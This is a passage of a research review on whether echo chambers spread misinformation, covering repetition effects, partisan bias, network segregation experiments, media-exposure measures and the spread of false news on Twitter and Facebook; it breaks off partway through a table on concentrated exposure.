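In the standard test of the illusory truth effect, people first see a set of statements, such as "The zipper was invented in Norway", and do a task unrelated to truth, often rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements. Researchers usually rotate the statements between groups, so that each statement is old for some people and new for others. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of old and new statements.

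Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 SD. For news headlines the effect was only 0.17 SD, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.34. Headlines resemble political falsehoods more than trivia does, so the smaller estimate is the better guide here.

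The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is often sensible, because people tend to repeat true things.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them a week later to rate how true the statements were. In the first experiment, statements people had seen before averaged 4.49 on a scale from 1 to 6, and new ones averaged 3.76. Belief kept rising with repetition, but the second encounter added the most and later ones added progressively less.

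To get closer to daily life, Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, texted people five trivia statements a day for 15 days. The 435 participants saw the key statements between 1 and 16 times, counting the final survey. Each doubling of the number of views increased belief by about the same amount, whether from 1 to 2 or from 8 to 16. Spacing the repetitions several days apart rather than on consecutive days made no detectable difference.

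Seeing a statement 16 times instead of once raised its rating by between 0.7 and 1 point on a six-point scale. This is a range because the paper describes its regression in two ways, which imply different totals. True statements scored 0.93 points higher than false ones, so a false statement seen 16 times seemed roughly as believable as a true one seen for the first time.

These effects don't require an echo chamber, and the shape of the curve limits how much an echo chamber can add through repetition alone. Suppose a false claim reaches someone with a mixed feed 4 times and someone in an echo chamber 16 times. The second person would rate it 0.35 to 0.5 points higher, which is no more than the first person's rating rose between the first and fourth views.

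An echo chamber might also make a repeated claim more convincing because many people repeat it. Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, tested this in three experiments with 718 people. They varied whether one social media user shared a headline several times or several users shared it once each, and whether the wording changed. Repetition raised belief to a similar degree in every case.

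People respond to agreement they can see at a glance. Pillai and Fazio cite earlier experiments in which readers agreed more with a post when its commenters agreed with each other. But readers don't seem to keep track of who said what when posts are scattered through a feed. A like count is visible at a glance, so it might work more like the comments than like the scattered posts. Pillai and Fazio didn't test this, because they varied who repeated a claim, not the number of likes beside it.

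### Knowledge, warnings and distrust

Knowing that a claim is false does little to stop repetition from making it more believable. Hassan and Barber cite research in which repetition raised belief in statements that contradicted what people already knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". The evidence on absurd claims is mixed. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition made highly implausible statements more believable, while Ye and colleagues cite others in which it did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible ones. This may be partly because a small rise in belief is hard to detect when nearly everyone picks the bottom of the scale.

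General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference in the pooled studies. What people did when they first encountered a statement, and any sign of whether that specific statement was true, mattered much more.

| First encounter with the statement | Effect of repetition (SD) |
|---|---|
| Reading passively | 0.47 |
| Judging whether it is true | 0.10 |
| No sign of whether it is true | 0.43 |
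| A sign that it is true | 0.70 |
| A sign that it is false | −0.18 |

Ye and colleagues did not adjust these figures for other differences between the studies, so the comparisons are approximate. The 0.10 for people who judged truth straight away could be due to chance. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), a study of advertising claims, also found no effect of repetition when people focused on accuracy. This protection may not last, though, since Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it disappeared after about two days.

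The negative number in the last row means that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. How people are told that a statement is false seems to matter a lot. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, while telling people afterwards which statements were false had a large one. Each estimate comes from only a handful of results.

Someone with a mixed feed may see a false claim alongside objections to it, while someone in an echo chamber may see it alongside approval. The same number of repetitions could therefore lower the first person's belief in the claim and raise the second person's.

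*New study reveals correlation between Trump's repeated falsehoods and public misperceptions* (2023) describes a survey in which 301 Republicans and 453 other Americans rated 150 of Donald Trump's claims without knowing that they were his. The more often Trump had repeated a false claim, the more Republicans believed it and the less Democrats did. The survey is correlational, so Trump may have repeated claims that his supporters already liked.

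Experiments that control repetition give more mixed results on whether it makes people believe claims hostile to their own side. Mary Jiang of the Australian National University led the experiments in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. USC reports that a single repetition made climate sceptics' claims more credible even to the participants most alarmed about climate change. But *Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians* reports that the effect disappears when people distrust the politician making the claim. It argues that people have no good reason to be persuaded by repetition from a distrusted source. These results are compatible if readers discount claims they connect with someone they distrust, but not claims that merely contradict their views.

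### Agreement with one's own side

People find a claim more believable the first time they see it if it favors their political side, so this mechanism doesn't require an echo chamber either. But an echo chamber would expose them to more such claims.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled data from 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. On average, people rated true news 1.12 SD more accurate than fact-checked false news. This gap did not differ significantly between news that suited their politics and news that went against them, but people were 0.78 SD more sceptical of the latter.

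Those two numbers are not directly comparable, because Pfänder and Altay define scepticism as the distance between people's ratings of true news and the top of the scale, minus the distance between their ratings of false news and the bottom. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 4, people give news that suits their side an average of 3.0 if it is true and 2.0 if it is false. Both distances are 1, so the scepticism score is 0. If they rate news that suits the other side 0.4 points lower, at 2.6 and 1.6, the distances are 1.4 and 0.6 and the score is 0.8. The score changes by twice as much as the ratings, so a shift of 0.78 SD means that partisan fit raised the typical rating by about 0.39 SD, roughly a third of the effect of truth.

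Most of this came from people's clear scepticism towards the other side's news (0.58 SD). Their ratings of their own side's news leaned towards belief, but by an amount that could be due to chance (0.20 SD). In a mixed feed, partisans would therefore often reject true stories that suit their opponents.

Before the 2020 election, Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, showed 1,730 Americans real headlines and invented ones such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion". Participants' belief in a headline depended more on whether it suited their opinion of Trump than on whether it was true. Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* contrasts this with a 2021 review, which estimated that truth had more than four times as much influence as political fit.

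Schwalbe and colleagues attribute the difference to method. They hid the headlines' sources and told participants that the study was about memory and communication, whereas people who know a study is about fake news may try harder to be accurate. That is a good reason to take their result seriously. But the ratio also depends on which headlines researchers choose, because some falsehoods are much easier to spot than others. Neither "four times" nor "less than one" is likely to hold everywhere.

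A one-sided media diet was one of the strongest predictors of this bias, along with extreme views of Trump and confidence in the objectivity of one's own side. But people who are already biased may choose one-sided media.

### Motivated reasoning or inattention

Researchers disagree about why people accept and share falsehoods that suit their side. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people use their intelligence to defend conclusions they want to reach. Another is that people can usually tell true from false but don't stop to think, especially when deciding what to share. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since a reminder to think about accuracy should help inattentive people but do little for motivated ones.

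The best evidence for motivated reasoning comes from skilled reasoners. Schwalbe and colleagues found partisan bias at every level of education and analytic ability. Participants who scored well on an analytic reasoning test were better at telling real headlines from fake ones when the accurate answer suited their politics, which suggests that they applied their skill selectively.

The main evidence that people share false claims through inattention is that they judge accuracy better than their sharing suggests. PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests* describes four experiments in which participants could distinguish true headlines from false ones when asked to, but whether a headline was true made no difference to whether they would share it. The experiments also found that political bias predicted belief in false headlines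 better than the ability to spot them did, which supports the rival explanation, political bias. Participants might also have ignored accuracy when sharing because they didn't care about it, rather than because they forgot to consider it.

Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether inattention and dislike of the other party lead people to share false news. Among people who report sharing political news, a reminder about accuracy modestly improved the quality of what they said they would share. Making people feel warmer towards the other party relative to their own had no measurable effect on their intentions to share true or false news. Inattention therefore explains at least part of the problem, though the modest improvement leaves room for other causes. The second result weakens the case that polarization leads people to spread falsehoods because they dislike their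 opponents.

Simple motivated reasoning would also predict that people judge a story less critically when it flatters their side. In *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* (2023), a representative sample of Hungarians instead distinguished real from fake news better when it suited their politics. Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference in either direction in their pooled data.

*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023) raises the possibility that partisan bias comes from people using what they already know, without any motive. Someone whose newspapers have reported for years that a certain politician takes bribes has some reason to believe the next bribery story. An echo chamber could then cause the bias by supplying the earlier stories, and an experiment that shows people twenty headlines in one sitting would miss that effect because it happened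 long before the experiment began.

### Like-minded feeds and networks

In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers and Fake News*, Rhodes (2021) imitated a filter bubble by having Americans read ten short stories, either all fake or half fake. Each set contained stories that suited Democrats, stories that suited Republicans or a mixture. Democrats found fake stories more believable in a set that suited their politics than in a mixed set. Republicans believed them at about the same rate either way.

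Rhodes concluded that breaking up filter bubbles might help only with more progressive users. The result is hard to interpret. A set of stories that suits the reader's politics contains more that the reader would believe anyway, so partisan fit alone could explain the Democrats' result, but it should have affected Republicans too. In his earlier dissertation, *Echo Chambers and Misinformation* (2019), Rhodes also found that like-minded discussion groups made people think more impulsively and less critically. He pointed out that most consumers of fake news are Republicans, the group for whom his mixed feeds made no difference.

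Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2023), in *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation*, separated the effect of people's contacts on what they believe from the effect on which messages reach them. They built 16 social networks, each with 48 liberals and 48 conservatives, and gave each person six neighbours. In half of the networks, about three of a person's neighbours shared their politics, and in the other half more than five did. They then released 32 messages about social science findings into each network, half of them false, and asked participants to share only what they believed. Participants did not know their neighbours' politics and could not receive the same message twice, so neither partisan pressure nor repetition could affect the result.

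People were about equally willing to share false messages that suited their side in the segregated networks (36.5%) and the mixed ones (35.8%). But 70.6% of people in the segregated networks received such messages, compared with 35.5% in the mixed ones. The share of false messages among everything people passed on was 7.2 percentage points higher in the segregated networks.

Stein and colleagues predicted this with a model in which a message has a baseline chance of being shared, which rises by some amount for allies and falls by the same amount for opponents. For example, an implausible message might have a baseline of 25% and a partisan adjustment of 15 points, so that allies share it 40% of the time and opponents 10%. If half of each sharer's six neighbours have already seen it and the other three are all allies, those three produce an average of 1.2 new shares, and the message keeps spreading.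 If the three are a mix of allies and opponents, they produce about 0.75, and it dies out. A plausible message with a baseline of 70% spreads easily either way, averaging about 2.6 new shares among allies and 2.1 in a mixed group.

This mechanism needs an echo chamber, but the echo chamber doesn't have to change anybody's judgement. It also needs false messages to be less plausible than true ones, and Stein and colleagues chose their messages to meet that condition. If a falsehood were as believable as the truth, segregation wouldn't favour it.

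### Outrage and novelty

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, define moral outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong. In two experiments, they showed Americans 20 true and false headlines, only some of which were likely to provoke outrage. They asked 730 people how likely they were to share each headline and another 745 how accurate each one was.

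People were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, by about the same amount whether the headlines were true or false. Outrage did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, but the estimate is imprecise. Its range of uncertainty is more than one and a half times as wide as the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines, so outrage could still have a sizeable effect in either direction. Outrage could also raise or lower belief in every headline equally without changing how well people distinguish true from false.

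McLoughlin and colleagues also studied more than a million links on Facebook. Links with more anger reactions had more shares from people who had not opened them, particularly when the source was unreliable. Other emotional reactions were also associated with unread sharing, so this may not be specific to outrage. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people can share a false story to express a moral stance and, if someone points out that it is false, say they only meant it was outrageous if true.

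Other research does connect anger with belief. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reviews studies in which angrier people were worse at distinguishing true headlines from false ones, and people improved when they reduced their emotions. It also describes a study in which angry language in an article made readers more sceptical of it, so a story that makes readers angry may be more convincing than one written in angry language.

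The evidence on novelty is more indirect. Pfänder and Altay note that false news tends to be more novel and surprising than true news, which attracts attention but may also help people recognise it as false. Novelty and repetition should have opposite effects on belief, because a surprising claim is unfamiliar by definition. They could still work in sequence, since a memorable claim might seem more familiar the next time someone sees it. Participants in the study by Schwalbe and colleagues remembered fake headlines better than real ones, whichever side the headlines favoured.

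Repetition may also reduce outrage. Pillai and co-authors texted 607 people headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoings they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than new ones. An echo chamber that repeats the same scandal could therefore make it more believable but less shocking.

Outrage raised willingness to share in people who were reading a list of headlines alone, so it does not need like-minded company.

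### Headlines in a survey and claims in daily life

Survey experiments draw people's attention to accuracy by asking about it. This probably makes people look better at spotting falsehoods than they are when scrolling. It may also weaken the effect of repetition, which was much larger among passive readers than among people who judged truth straight away. But surveys probably exaggerate the danger of misinformation by showing everyone false headlines, often as many as true ones. Outside surveys, how often people see false stories depends on whom they follow and what they choose to read.

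People also weigh a false post in a feed against what they already know about the subject. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw posts promoting false political narratives, either repeated word for word or reworded by AI. Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the claims, and the estimated effect of repeating the exact claim word for word was almost zero. Fazio and colleagues found clear effects of repetition outside the laboratory, but they used trivia that participants knew little about and paid people to answer every message.

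Ratings on a scale are also a weak guide to what people do. Moving from "possibly true" to "probably true" on a claim about the capital of Chile has no practical consequences for the person answering. The same shift on whether an election was stolen might lead them to protest, withhold a vote or do nothing differently.

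## How much like-minded content people see

Researchers measure how much like-minded content people see by recording whom they follow, what appears in their feeds and which articles they open. The results conflict. Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the idea that echo chambers are common on social media, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support.

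### What each method counts

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different things. For example, they could describe Maria, an invented user who supports a left-wing party, in four accurate ways.

| What researchers count | Result for Maria | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts she reposts | 19 of 20 come from her own side | Posts she reads but doesn't repost |
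| Political accounts she follows | 35 of 50 are on her own side | Which posts the platform shows her |
| Everything in her feed in a week | 45 of 1,000 posts are political and from her own side | Everything outside the platform |
| All the news sources she names in a survey | Public television, a right-leaning local paper and a left-leaning website | How much attention she pays to each |

Maria looks trapped in an echo chamber in the first row and well informed in the last.

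According to Hartmann and colleagues, 85 of the 129 studies used large datasets from the platforms. Researchers typically draw a network of who follows or reposts whom, use an algorithm to find clusters in it, and check whether the members of each cluster share the same politics. They usually do, because people tend to connect with others like themselves. Another 20 studies were surveys, most of which asked about social media in general or people's whole media diet, including television and newspapers. These mostly found that people come across plenty of views from the other side.

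Network studies are likely to overstate how much like-minded content people see, because they overrepresent very active users, who tend to be more partisan. Some also infer people's politics from the accounts they follow and then report that people follow accounts that share their politics, which is partly circular. Surveys probably understate like-minded exposure, because people like to say that they hear both sides and don't remember most of what they scroll past.

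The 76 to 26 split is therefore a poor guide to how common echo chambers are, because it depends heavily on which method was popular, and network data from Twitter used to be cheap and easy to get. Hartmann and colleagues also left "selective exposure" and "content exposure" out of their search terms to keep the number of results manageable, which probably excluded some of the studies most likely to contain evidence against echo chambers. They also discuss Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study as counter-evidence because of its results on polarization, although it found that most of what people see on Facebook comes from like-minded sources.

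### The isolation index

Studies of news audiences often use the isolation index, a measure from research on racial segregation. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, applied it to American news. They calculated the percentage of each outlet's audience that was conservative, ignoring people who called themselves middle of the road. They then averaged this percentage over all the visits conservatives made, did the same for liberals, and subtracted the liberal average from the conservative one.

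If conservatives use sources whose audiences are 60% conservative on average, and liberals use sources whose audiences are 45% conservative on average, the index is 15 points. It is 0 if both groups divide their visits among outlets in the same way, and 100 if they never use the same outlet.

The index is lower than many people would expect for a given amount of sorting. Suppose a country has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and only two news sites, equally large. One site's audience is 60% conservative and the other's is 40%. Conservatives make 60% of their visits to the first site and 40% to the second, so the average conservative share of the audience across their visits is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52%. For liberals it is 48%, so the index is only 4 points. The last column of the table translates Gentzkow and Shapiro's results into this two-site example.

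| Setting | Isolation index (points) | Audiences of two equal sites that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|
| Magazines | 2.9 | 59% and 41% conservative |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 | 60% and 40% |
| Online news | 7.5 | 64% and 36% |
| National newspapers | 10.4 | 66% and 34% |
| Workplaces | 16.8 | 70% and 30% |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 | 72% and 28% |
| Family | 24.3 | 75% and 25% |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 | 78% and 22% |

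Online news was more segregated by ideology than most other news but much less segregated than people's families and friends. The gap between news and personal contacts is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the survey of personal contacts asked how many "strongly" liberal or conservative people respondents knew, and leaving out everyone with milder views makes social circles look more divided.

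Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute the low online figure to the dominance of a few large, fairly centrist sites. Four of them, including Yahoo! News and CNN, received more than half of all visits. Small partisan sites had extreme audiences, but their visitors also visited other sites. People who visited Rush Limbaugh's website were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site.

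These data are from 2009, before most people got news through social media. Television has also changed since then. PsyPost's *Partisan segregation more prominent among TV audiences than online news audiences* (2022) describes a study of 2016 to 2019 in which television audiences had become more segregated than online news audiences.

### Political articles and whole websites

A segregation index based on whole websites can miss differences in what liberals and conservatives read on the same site. If both groups visit a newspaper's site equally often, but liberals read its columns on abortion and conservatives read its crime reports, the index for the site is 0 even though the two groups have read nothing in common. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a post on the blog solomonmg, argues that this problem has led much past research to understate segregation.

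Gentzkow and Shapiro anticipated the objection and measured segregation on two days when nearly everyone was reading about the same event, the 2007 Virginia Tech shootings and the 2008 presidential election. It was no higher than usual. This is somewhat reassuring about major events, but it doesn't show what people choose to read on an ordinary day.

Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, looked at individual articles. They combined survey answers from 7,775 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States with the same people's browsing histories for three months in 2019. They trained a classifier to separate political articles from sport, weather, entertainment and other news. They also varied how long someone had to stay on a page for the visit to count. Commercial audience data often counts a visit of three seconds,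 which is too short to read much.

In all six countries, people sorted themselves by ideology more when reading political news than other news, and more on visits of at least two minutes than on brief ones. For long visits to political articles in the United States, the isolation index approached 30 points, about the level Gentzkow and Shapiro had found among trusted friends. Spain and Italy had the widest divides among the European countries.

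Most people in the same data read little political news. News sites accounted for between 0.8% (in the United States) and 2.7% (in Spain) of all website visits. In each country, at least half of the participants did not spend two minutes on any one political article in three months. The high index therefore describes a fairly small group of readers. People interested in politics made most of the visits to political news, and their choices were more one-sided than other people's.

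Hartmann and colleagues describe survey research that seems to contradict this last finding, linking political interest to a lower risk of being in an echo chamber. Both findings could be true, since someone who reads forty political articles a month, thirty of them from their own side, can still come across more opposing views than someone who reads two.

Mangold and colleagues also measured how evenly each person divided their political reading between left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Their measure, Simpson's D, is the chance that two randomly drawn visits by the same person went to different categories. Someone with nine visits to right-wing outlets and one to a centrist outlet scores 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The average in the United States was below 0.2 for long visits, which suggests very narrow reading but is weak evidence of partisan echo chambers. People who read only centrist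 outlets score 0, and so does anyone who read just one political article, so the many light readers pull the average down.

Their data cover computers but not phones, and the participants were volunteers from a market research panel. The differences between political and other news are therefore more trustworthy than the exact levels.

### Facebook in 2020

Browsing histories show which sites people visit but not what they see while scrolling through a feed. Nyhan and colleagues had data on what appeared in the feeds of every adult in the United States who used Facebook at least once in the month before 17 August 2020. They used Facebook's classifier, which predicts whether each user is liberal or conservative, and scored pages and groups by the average leaning of their audiences. Friends, pages and groups counted as like-minded if they clearly leaned the user's way, cross-cutting if they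 clearly leaned the other way, and neither if they were near the middle.

From late June to late September 2020, 50.4% of what the median user saw came from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. But political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%.

Like-minded content on Facebook isn't necessarily political, because the classification applies to the source, not the post. A conservative who sees a conservative cousin's holiday photos has seen like-minded content, as has one who sees a picture of a deer from a hunting page whose followers are mostly conservative. People in the control group of Nyhan and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 267 posts a day. If 6.9% were political and 55% of those came from like-minded sources, which are the medians for all users, they would have seen roughly ten like-minded political posts a day. In *Brendan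 Nyhan*, an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Nyhan said that to a first approximation Americans are not trapped in echo chambers of political content, because "they barely pay attention to politics at all".

Reporting only the small share of politics would also be misleading, because the political posts people saw came mostly from their own side. Like-minded sources outnumbered cross-cutting ones by more than three to one. Nyhan and colleagues point out that non-political posts may also strengthen people's sense of belonging to one side. Someone whose feed is full of church events or Pride parades learns something about which group they belong to, even if none of the posts mention policy.

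The two facts also affect what an experiment on feeds is likely to find, because reducing posts from like-minded sources, as Nyhan and colleagues later did, mostly removes posts that have nothing to do with politics.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), which studied the same election season, reached a more worrying conclusion. It covered 208 million users and looked only at political news. It found that ideological segregation was high, and that it increased from the stories people could have seen to the stories they did see, and again to the stories they engaged with. David Lazer, who co-led the research, said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that pages and groups drove this much more than friends did.

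The two studies are compatible because one describes the whole feed and the other describes a small part of it. Someone whose feed is mostly family photos and recipes can still see almost no political stories that reach the other side.

### How much politics different groups see

Averages for all of Facebook hide large differences between demographic groups. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 Americans to share the lists of public pages and groups they followed. The researchers then collected 193 million posts that a sample of these pages and groups published between 2012 and 2023, and used a language model to identify the political ones.

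About 18% of the posts were political, after weighting the participants to match the population. The share was 12% for people aged 18 to 24 and 25% for those aged 65 and over. It was about 14% for Hispanic users and 20% for white and Asian users, and higher for men than for women. The gaps by age and ethnicity lasted throughout the ten years.

This 18% isn't directly comparable with the 6.9% that Nyhan and colleagues found, because Zaman and colleagues counted everything the pages and groups published, whether or not it reached the user's feed, and left out posts from friends. They cite reports by Facebook's owner, Meta, in which followed sources supplied 30% to 40% of what people saw in 2021 and 2022. If 18% of that was political, it would make up about 5% to 7% of the feed, not counting political posts from friends.

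Openly political pages published 16% of the political posts, news pages published 44%, and pages about other things, such as hobbies, published 31%. Studies that count only political pages therefore miss most of the political posts people might see. A language model rated most of the political posts as close to the centre on a left–right scale, although it judged them from their text alone.

Zaman and colleagues did not ask participants about their own politics, so their data can show that one group was offered more political content than another, but not whether that content matched the group's views. Their results on young people's feeds are also hard to interpret. On average, users aged 18 to 24 were offered the most left-leaning content, but the paper also reports that younger people were offered more content that was clearly right-leaning.

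### The minority with one-sided diets

Ross Arguedas and colleagues estimate in their review that 6% to 8% of the British public are in partisan echo chambers for online news. They report that in several other countries, including the United States, only a small minority, often a few per cent, get all their news from partisan sources. Many people rely on a single source, but it is usually a large broadcaster with a politically mixed audience.

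The minority who see mostly like-minded content is larger on Facebook. In Nyhan and colleagues' data, 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and 23.1% got less than a quarter. For political posts alone, 29% got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Someone who sees only a few political posts can easily exceed that share by chance, so the 29% probably includes many people who barely see politics.

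The British and Facebook figures differ partly because it is much easier to have a one-sided feed than a one-sided news diet. The Facebook measure includes friends and non-political posts. Even so, about a fifth of the 231 million Americans who use Facebook each month, or about 48 million people, have one-sided feeds.

The minority is spread unevenly across the political spectrum. Across the six countries they studied, Mangold and colleagues found the closest thing to an echo chamber among American conservatives, many of whom got their political news mainly from Fox News or outlets further to the right, such as Breitbart. They found no equally strong concentration among American liberals.

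### Online networks and neighbourhoods

Whether a like-minded feed is unusual depends on how like-minded people's surroundings are offline. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025) compared the two settings for about 950,000 American voters whose Twitter accounts they could match to public voter records. Offline, they calculated the share of each voter's 1,000 nearest neighbours who belonged to the voter's party. Online, they calculated the same share for the accounts each voter followed, estimating those accounts' politics from the politicians they followed.

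Brown and colleagues use "isolation" to mean the share of a person's neighbours who belong to the same party as that person, which is different from the isolation index. A score of 0.71 means that 71% of the neighbours do.

| | Least isolated tenth (upper limit) | Median | Most isolated tenth (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, neighbours | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Democrats, Twitter | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
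| Republicans, neighbours | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Republicans, Twitter | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The typical voter of either party had slightly more like-minded neighbours than like-minded accounts on Twitter. For the typical Republican, Twitter was almost evenly split. But Republicans varied much more in how like-minded their surroundings were online than offline, and the most isolated tenth on Twitter were more isolated than the most isolated tenth at home. Republicans over 60 were also more isolated online. People who want to surround themselves with allies can do it more fully online, because following an account takes one click and moving house is expensive.

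The gap between the medians is only 5 or 6 points, and it depends on treating a neighbour and a followed account as equivalent, which they probably aren't. A person may never discuss politics with the family across the road but may follow a political account that posts ten times a day. Brown and colleagues surveyed 2,270 people and found that those with like-minded neighbours also tended to have like-minded friends and co-workers, so neighbourhoods are a reasonable stand-in for offline life. Their Twitter data covers whom people followed, not what the platform showed them, and Twitter has changed a lot since they collected it.

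*Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2024) also found that Americans' offline surroundings were more segregated by party than their online ties, using data on who spends time in the same places. Offline segregation is growing. In *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth to new voters and people who change party, not to people moving to live near others in their party.

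Voters with more like-minded neighbours also followed more like-minded accounts, so one-sided feeds partly reflect people's lives offline. These voters might be following people they know, or the same preferences might shape where they live and whom they follow.

Americans on Facebook see far more content from their own side than from the other, and people who read a lot of political news choose it selectively. But in every country with good data, most people are not cut off from opposing views. A few per cent of people in many countries may be, as may a larger share of American conservatives.

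None of these figures can show whether the exposure changes anyone's views, because they don't include what the same people would have thought if they had seen something else. If contact with opponents makes people more extreme, as some formal models assume, then the relatively mixed networks on Twitter would be more polarizing than like-minded ones.

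## How false news spreads and who sees it

In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, false messages reached about twice as many of the people whose politics they suited in segregated networks as in mixed ones, although people in both were about equally willing to share them. How much this matters on real platforms depends on how false stories spread and who sees them.

### Rumours on Facebook and Twitter

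In 2016 Michela Del Vicario and colleagues compared public Facebook pages about science news with pages about conspiracy theories. According to *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*, they found that users fell into separate clusters and that those who shared the same kind of story tended to be friends. A companion paper, *Echo Chambers* (Del Vicario, Vivaldo and colleagues, 2016), treats people's preference for information that fits their beliefs as the main influence on how posts spread.

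These results show that conspiracy stories circulate among people who like them, but not whether falsehoods travel differently from the truth, because Del Vicario and colleagues sorted stories by type of page and did not check which were true. In 2018, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral made this criticism in *The spread of true and false news online* and tried to address it. They took claims that six fact-checking organisations had ruled on, searched Twitter for replies linking to those rulings, and traced each disputed tweet back to its origin and forward through its retweets.

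"The spread of true and false news online" covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is one original tweet plus its unbroken chain of retweets, so a claim that ten people tweet independently has ten cascades. The largest 1% of false cascades routinely involved 1,000 to 100,000 people, while true ones rarely involved more than 1,000. These figures count people who tweeted or retweeted a claim, not everyone who saw it. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and false political news spread furthest.

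Influential accounts and bots don't explain why falsehoods spread more than true claims. People who spread falsehoods had fewer followers, and bots sped up true and false claims equally. After allowing for each account's followers, activity and age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted. False claims were also more novel, compared with what the same users had seen in the previous 60 days, and they drew more surprise and disgust in replies. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, found that emotional wording also helps to explain which falsehoods spread. Novelty and emotional wording can both have these effects without an echo chamber.

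The sample covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. It leaves out accurate news reports that nobody disputes, so its "true" stories are mostly ones that somebody had reason to doubt.

Counting by cascade can also make falsehoods look more dominant than they are. True claims were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. If 2,000 people independently tweet a true report and each gets five retweets, the report has 12,000 sharers, but each cascade has only six. If one person's hoax gets 10,000 retweets, it has fewer sharers in total, but all 10,001 are in a single cascade.

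### Bigger cascades or different ones

False cascades also had a different shape from true ones, running through more steps from person to person. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found no such difference between true and false cascades of the same size, so the difference in shape doesn't by itself show that falsehoods have their own way of spreading.

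To see why, suppose everyone has two followers. When someone shares a story, each follower has a 20% chance of sharing it too if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The stories are otherwise identical.

| | True story | False story |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sharers | 1.7 | 5 |
| Chance of getting at least two steps from the first poster | 14% | 45% |
| Among cascades with exactly three sharers, the proportion that form a chain | 80% | 80% |

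The false story travels deeper simply because people are more willing to share it. If each person has two followers, a cascade with three sharers can be a fan, in which both of the first poster's followers share the story, or a chain, in which one follower shares it and then one of that person's followers does. A fan can form in one way and a chain in four. Any fan or chain requires two people to share the story after the first poster and four to ignore it, so chains are four times as common as fans whatever the chance of sharing.

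The false stories in the Twitter data still had larger cascades than the true ones. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news spread in much the same way and differ mainly in how "infectious" they are. Reducing the average chance that people pass on false news might be enough to limit its spread.

A cascade's shape is poor evidence about echo chambers because it doesn't show why a story was infectious. The story may be more exciting, or it may reach people who are readier to believe it. Like-minded neighbours would be readier to believe it, which is how segregation kept implausible messages circulating in Stein and colleagues' experiment.

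### A few people see and share most of it

Grinberg and colleagues (2019) studied 16,442 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election. About 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1%, or 16 people, accounted for nearly 80% of shares from those sources.

An average doesn't show how unevenly exposure to false news is spread. Suppose 100 people see 1,000 links to false news in a month, an average of 10 each. If one of them sees 800, the other 99 see an average of about two each.

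The pattern recurs across platforms and types of content. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, collect these examples:

| Content | Group | Group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to links from dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 80% |
| Exposure to tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% of users | 70% |
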